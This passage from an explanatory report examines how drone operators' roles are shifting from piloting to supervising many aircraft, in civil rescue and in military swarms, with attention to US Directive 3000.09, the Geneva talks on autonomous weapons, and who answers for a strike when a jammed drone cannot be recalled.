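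The second case is the hardest, because the coordinator did have a command that would have worked. If investigators look only at that drone, they may conclude that she was careless. They need to reconstruct what all four drones were showing her and ask whether anyone could have reached the fourth alarm soon enough. That requires logs of the alarms and her actions as well as the flight paths.

It makes sense to place the duty on the company because it chooses the aircraft, staffing and procedures, and can afford to change them. This also discourages managers from giving one person 20 drones and then blaming her for missing an alarm. The drone's maker is better placed than the company to find errors in the positioning software, and Part 108 would require it to test the aircraft and set limits on its use. But the maker can't be responsible for every place a customer decides to fly. If the manual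 forbids flight without GPS and the company sends the drone under dense trees anyway, the company is mostly at fault.

The strongest reason to keep a certificated pilot is that she is better placed to refuse a flight. Part 107 gives her final authority, and the FAA can suspend her certificate if she misuses that authority, so she has a personal reason to reject a fifth drone or a flight in bad weather. A coordinator without a certificate may depend entirely on the employer that wants the flight to go ahead. Part 108 could reduce this problem by giving all coordinators, certificated or not, an explicit right to refuse and protection from punishment for refusing.

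Critics also doubt that aircraft can fly public-service missions without an active pilot. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone that flies a set grid over a wildfire while a person adjusts its work as the ground crew sends instructions. That person needs authority over the mission but may not need to steer. Debating whether the job requires control sticks can therefore distract regulators from the more useful question of whether that person can stop the drone, change its task and keep it away from people quickly enough.

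In a large company, the person who sets the ratio, the supervisor and the coordinator may be three different people. In a rescue team of two volunteers, one person may do all three jobs, so moving the duty from the pilot to the organisation does little to protect that person. DLA Piper reports that small operators and public safety agencies also objected to the cost of the required safety systems and staff. A county or national rescue service could take on the organisation's duty for its local teams. It could approve the drones, run the simulator training and set a maximum ratio before a rescue begins, when no one is under pressure to launch another drone.

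## How far have armed forces changed the operator's role, and who decides on an attack?

A rescue service can set its ratio of drones to people before a search begins, but armed forces have to set theirs with too few trained crews and an enemy who jams both GPS and the radio link. This gives them even more reason to turn pilots into mission commanders. They also have to settle who decides on an attack, a question no rescue team faces. If the valley operator's software mistakes a warm rock for the hiker, the ground team loses an hour, but a similar mistake by an armed drone may kill someone.

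Accounts of military drones often do not distinguish between what soldiers use in combat, what they have tried on a training range and what a company says its product can do. Reports from Ukraine include all three.

### Ukrainian crews and small groups of drones

*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that even the smallest drones can take up to six people each to control and maintain, unless they follow a programmed path. At six people each, three drones would need 18. If one person in each crew does the steering, putting all three drones under one operator would save only two people.

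In some Ukrainian units, the operator no longer steers the drones but still chooses the targets. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, supplies a system called Pasika, whose drones find their own way to a preselected area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, credits Pasika with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account is better evidence of use in combat than the company's description of Pasika as a "cheat code", but it omits the number of attacks, the number of failures and how many drones each operator handled.

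Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one operator in charge of a scout and two bombers. The operator found a target with the scout and sent both bombers, which attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25 drones, but that claim doesn't include how many people were needed to run them.

Other companies' statements provide weaker evidence of use in combat. Auterion, an American supplier, says its software lets drones attack targets in order of priority and hand a lost drone's target to another. The Straits Times says this "may already be in use in Ukraine" but does not confirm it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, lists autonomous bombing, target identification and navigation without GPS as its next challenges, so these are still plans.

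The sight of many drones in the air is weak evidence that one person is controlling many of them. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and one article suggests that swarms may have played a role. Several hundred ordinary crews, each flying one drone, could also have carried out these strikes. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that connect the drones are hard to expand. The American team at Fort Campbell had a similar problem in 2021, when its network for physical robots kept failing.

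### Trials in Britain and the United States

The British Army has flown a swarm of eight drones. In September 2026 Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, announced that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with the swarm, mainly to find out how it could help with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Two groups of companies, one led by BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, each built a version, and both were tested on representative battlefield tasks. Army operators now have the system, and more trials will follow in 2026 and 2027.

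Dstl calls the experiments a success and a "major step forward". Its statement shows that soldiers, not only engineers, have worked with the system for weeks, but it doesn't give the number of operators, their workload, how often they had to intervene or what happened when a link failed. It is still unknown whether one soldier could manage all eight aircraft.

The American project is more ambitious. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. It is meant to let one person command a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes increasingly difficult rounds, with companies dropping out if they fail one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the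 sponsoring organisations, wanted commanders to state desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes one of the orders the software has to interpret, which tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A vehicle without a link would have to determine what counts as a threat and whether it has crossed the line. The order "search the north bank first" leaves the same gaps, but more is at stake here.

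The guidance for companies requires software that works with an intermittent connection and shows operators realistically whether they can reach their vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible, but none of the interface studies in the earlier sections tested it. It also fits awkwardly with Donovan's wish that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", should *always* understand what the system is doing and why, because a commander can't know this about a vehicle that has been silent for ten minutes.

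On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that the programme had moved forward. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes a Navy SEAL on the project as saying that it is building tools to "cut operator workload". The announcement includes no measurements to support this. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators considered workload in live tests, and the department will publish the results once the competition ends. Those results could be very useful if they include how many vehicles each operator controlled, what went wrong and how long the operator took to notice.

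Officially, language models have a limited part in this. In February, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, with no authority over targets. But a translation error can still affect an attack. If the model turns "the far side of the bridge" into coordinates on the near side, the vehicles will search the wrong place.

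Demonstrations can make it hard to tell who chose the target. In January the Pentagon released a video of its first "Swarm Forge" experiment, in which a lead drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator says that the lead drone will identify what needs to be hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts may be true if the operator selected the tanks and the lead drone then recognised them, but someone who saw only the video would probably conclude that the drone had chosen them.

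The division of labour was clearer in a ground-robot test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026. After receiving a tip and satellite images of a simulated threat, an operator sent four vehicles to the area. One scouted ahead while the others waited. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory said that movement and detection were autonomous but that a person had to approve every engagement. Under that rule, a robot that loses its link can keep searching but can't fire.

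| Example | What the person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika, Ukraine | Picks targets for drones that are already circling | Combat use, described by a soldier and the company |
| Swarmer, three drones | Finds a target with the scout; two bombers attack it | Reported combat use in 2025 |
| Swarmer, up to 25 drones | Not stated | Company claim about tests |
| British Army, eight drones | Commands the group, mainly for reconnaissance | Government account of eight weeks of experiments |
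| Swarm Forge, four drones | Designates targets, according to the company | Short government video with simulated tanks |
| Fort Knox, four ground robots | Sends them to an area and approves each engagement | Government demonstration with simulated threats |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Commands a mixed fleet in plain language | Competition; results not yet published |

Armies are also reorganising before they have those results. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes as still a concept, with a path to establishing it due by October 2027. The US Army has meanwhile ordered an expansion of its career fields for uncrewed systems and robotics. That expansion seems at odds with the hope behind the Orchestrator, that an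 ordinary soldier without special training could command a whole group. Bainbridge would probably have backed the career fields, since she expected the most successful automation to need the most training. The two plans are compatible if soldiers can learn to give orders quickly but need years to learn to recognise when the software has misinterpreted them.

### Four decisions in one attack

The phrase "a human decides" can refer to at least four decisions: where to search, what counts as a target, whether to strike the particular thing the drone has found, and whether to abort. The decision on what counts as a target starts well above the commander, in her military's rules of engagement, its standing orders on when it may use force.

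| Decision | With a working link | When the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search | The commander sets the area and can change it | Her last order stands, and the drone applies it with its own position estimate |
| What counts as a target | The commander, within the rules of engagement | Her earlier description stands, and the drone compares what it senses with it |
| Whether to strike this one | The operator says yes or no | The operator, if she chose this target before the link failed; otherwise the drone decides or holds its fire |
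| Whether to abort | The operator or the drone | The drone, under an expiry time or another rule set beforehand |

A commander whose link is jammed has therefore made the first two decisions but can't revise them. She has made the third only if she had already picked out that particular target. She can't make the fourth, except through rules she gave the drone before it left. The aircraft in DARPA's CODE tests kept to their mission plan without a link, but DARPA's accounts don't show which of these decisions the software made.

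Pasika and Fort Knox leave the third decision with a person, so a jammer can prevent an attack but can't make the drone choose its own target. Some drones can lock on to a target that the operator has selected and finish the attack after the link fails. The operator then can't call the drone off, even if an ambulance stops beside the target in the last half minute.

Without GPS, the commander's decision about where to search may be the first to go wrong, although it seems the least troubling one to leave in force. If the drone's position estimate is 200 metres out, it may search a village that the commander deliberately excluded, while its log places it inside the permitted area. A spoofer could cause this deliberately. Permission to attack should therefore lapse once the possible position error is as large as the margin at the edge of the area.

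### Approving a type of target

A commander can approve a strike on one truck that she is looking at, or strikes on any military truck along a certain road during the next hour. A human authorises the attack in both cases, but in the second she may never see what the drone hits. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same distinction between approving a strike and activating a weapon that selects its own targets. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where.

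When a commander approves one strike, she judges what she can see, such as the truck, the people near it and the house behind it. To approve a type of target, she must instead predict what else will be on the road, how often the software will mistake it for a military truck, and whether the reasons for attacking will still hold in 50 minutes.

Such a forecast can quickly go out of date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road with 10 military trucks and 200 civilian ones, it will on average mark 9.5 military trucks and 4 civilian ones as military.

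share of marked trucks that are civilian = 4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) = 30 per cent

If people then flee a nearby town and the number of civilian trucks rises to 800, the software will mark 16 of them and the civilian share will rise to 63 per cent, even though the software's accuracy and the order haven't changed. A commander who knew only that the software was "95 per cent accurate" would have no warning of either result. With the link jammed, she wouldn't learn how the refugees had affected the search until it was too late to act.

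Individual approval can become a formality. If software sends one operator 20 requests in ten minutes, she has 30 seconds for each, and less if she also has to look after the drones. She may accept the software's label because she has no time to question it, as people prone to automation bias do. The number of drones per operator therefore affects who decides. An operator with four drones and a clear picture can make a real choice, which she could not do with 40, even if every strike still required her approval.

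### What the American directive requires

The best-known national policy is US Directive 3000.09. The latest published text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It sorts weapons by what the operator does, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a primer for Congress, and not by how advanced the technology is:

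- a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
- an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator;
- an operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can watch and override.

The directive requires every weapon system it covers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't say what level is appropriate. American officials say this is deliberate, because the right level for a system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea may be wrong for one that searches a town. On their reading, a commander can exercise this judgement when deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without anyone having to approve each strike or control the weapon by hand. Approving a type of target in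 an area could therefore satisfy the directive.

The directive does, however, require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review most new weapons that can select their own targets, once before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming attacks.

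Two of its provisions apply when the link is jammed. First, a weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Without a link it can't get instructions, so it has to stop. Second, a semi-autonomous weapon remains semi-autonomous when it loses its link. The 2012 version said explicitly that such a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets when communications fail, and the 2023 definition implies the same. A military that wants its drones to choose targets under jamming has to develop and review them as autonomous weapons from the start.

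People who work with these categories still mix them up. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without replacing them. An operator-supervised weapon is the easiest to misclassify, because it formally keeps that name even when someone jams its link and nobody can supervise it. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes extending the definition to the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it. This would cover a case that the present categories handle badly, in which an operator selects a target from a list that other software drew up.

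The directive's current text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews after that. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. In Congress, the House bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive, while the Senate bill is more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the new rules' chance of passing as uncertain.

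Other American documents point towards less human approval of individual strikes. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but didn't publish it. Bloomberg saw the text, and its report, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This doesn't contradict the doctrine's passage about future systems, because the official was describing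 current practice and didn't promise that it would continue.

### The Red Cross position and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed limits on what they may target, how long and over how large an area they may operate, and their use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

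A drone that picks its own targets under jamming would fail that last condition, however carefully its commander defined the area. Under the American directive, a commander's judgement before launch can be enough, but the ICRC also wants somebody to be able to step in afterwards.

People are treated differently for a practical reason as well as a moral one. A tank usually remains a military target until it is destroyed or abandoned, but a soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The only sign of that change may be a gesture that appears on camera for two seconds from a bad angle.

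States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The countries agreed that a group of government experts would spend up to two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a treaty, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026.

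About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

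Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The mandate goes further than another round of general discussion because the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. But the countries that opposed binding rules can oppose them again in two years. Some observers and former officers therefore want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, where the majority could proceed without the rest. Such a treaty might not bind any of the three countries that objected, even if 100 others joined.

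Anews points out that existing law still applies. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine has to notice this.

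### Should a drone strike when nobody can reach it?

Supporters of letting drones attack without live approval argue that the enemy can otherwise prevent an attack by jamming the control link, and will do so exactly when the drone is most needed. A force under attack would then lose positions and people to an opponent with fewer scruples.

They add that a jammed drone is still under human control, because it carries out the order of a commander who chose the area, the type of target and the hour. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back after firing, such as artillery shells, and Britain's Brimstone missiles have shared out targets among themselves within a salvo for more than 20 years.

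A drone is comparable to a shell only on a short flight towards a target that someone has chosen. A shell lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's information is about that old when it hits. A drone may search for half an hour and attack something that wasn't there when it took off. In this respect it is closer to a landmine, whose user doesn't know who will set it off. States have restricted mines partly for that reason.

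Supporters can answer by shortening the time and shrinking the area, which works well in some places. A commander who approves attacks on warships in an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes can predict quite well what the weapon will find. In a town, the limits might have to be so tight that picking the target herself before launch would work nearly as well.

Opponents have three main worries, which compound one another: the scene can change after the order is given, recognition software makes mistakes, and without a link nobody can call the drone off when either happens. A ceasefire might begin at 15:00 while a drone launched at 14:40 is still searching for targets. Weighing civilian harm against military gain is especially hard in advance, because the gain depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying a bridge guard may matter a great deal until the commander decides not to cross, and she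 cannot then send the drone new orders.

The best reply to the second worry is that human judgement is imperfect too. A tired operator with three seconds of broken video also makes mistakes, and she may be frightened or angry. Software could be more consistent, and designers could make it hold fire whenever its confidence is low. But a flaw shared by 50 drones may repeat on the same day, whereas one operator's error usually affects one strike. Holding fire also depends on the software estimating its own uncertainty correctly, and position estimators have shown that software can report high confidence when it is wrong by a wide margin. None of the Ukrainian, British or American accounts gives an error rate for people or for machines, so nobody can settle this point from public evidence.

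A jammed drone can also be useful without choosing its own targets. It can continue to search and bring its pictures back, retreat until it regains the link, or finish an attack on a target that a person chose before the jamming began. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block, although the cable limits where they can go. The need to work under jamming is therefore a good argument for autonomous navigation, but a weaker one for letting the drone choose whom to attack.

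Letting a drone attack without a communications link is easiest to justify when a person has already selected the target, the remaining flight is short and civilians are unlikely to come near. It becomes harder to justify the longer the drone searches and the more civilians are in the area. Nearly all the conditions that make the commander's forecast unreliable are present when a drone searches for people in a populated place, can't confirm its position and can't be stopped.

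### Who answers for a strike

The law of war places duties on states and people, and a machine can't take over those duties. According to the official summary, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the American directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. So the commander, the operator and whoever approved the mission can each be responsible for different parts of one attack.

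If an operator approved a particular strike, investigators can ask what was on her screen and whether a careful person would have approved it too. If a commander approved a type of target, they have to examine that earlier decision, including whether she had reason to expect civilians, what she had been told about the software's mistakes, and why she let the drone operate for an hour instead of ten minutes. Officials above her may share responsibility if they approved the weapon after little testing or gave her too many drones to supervise.

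An armed force would struggle to argue that jamming was unforeseeable. The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning harm to people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. An officer who sends a drone into heavy jamming knows that she may lose track of it and be unable to stop it, so it is fair to ask what she did about that risk.

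Even so, a wrongful death may not lead to a conviction. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who gave a reasonable order to software that then failed may have had neither. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack and could owe compensation, but holding the state responsible does little to identify who should have prevented the attack.

Investigators may also lack evidence. A delivery drone that crashes usually leaves a log they can read. An expendable attack drone destroys itself along with its images, its position estimate and any record of why its software chose the target, and it can't transmit a copy first if its link is jammed. Investigators might then have only the commander's order and the crater to examine.
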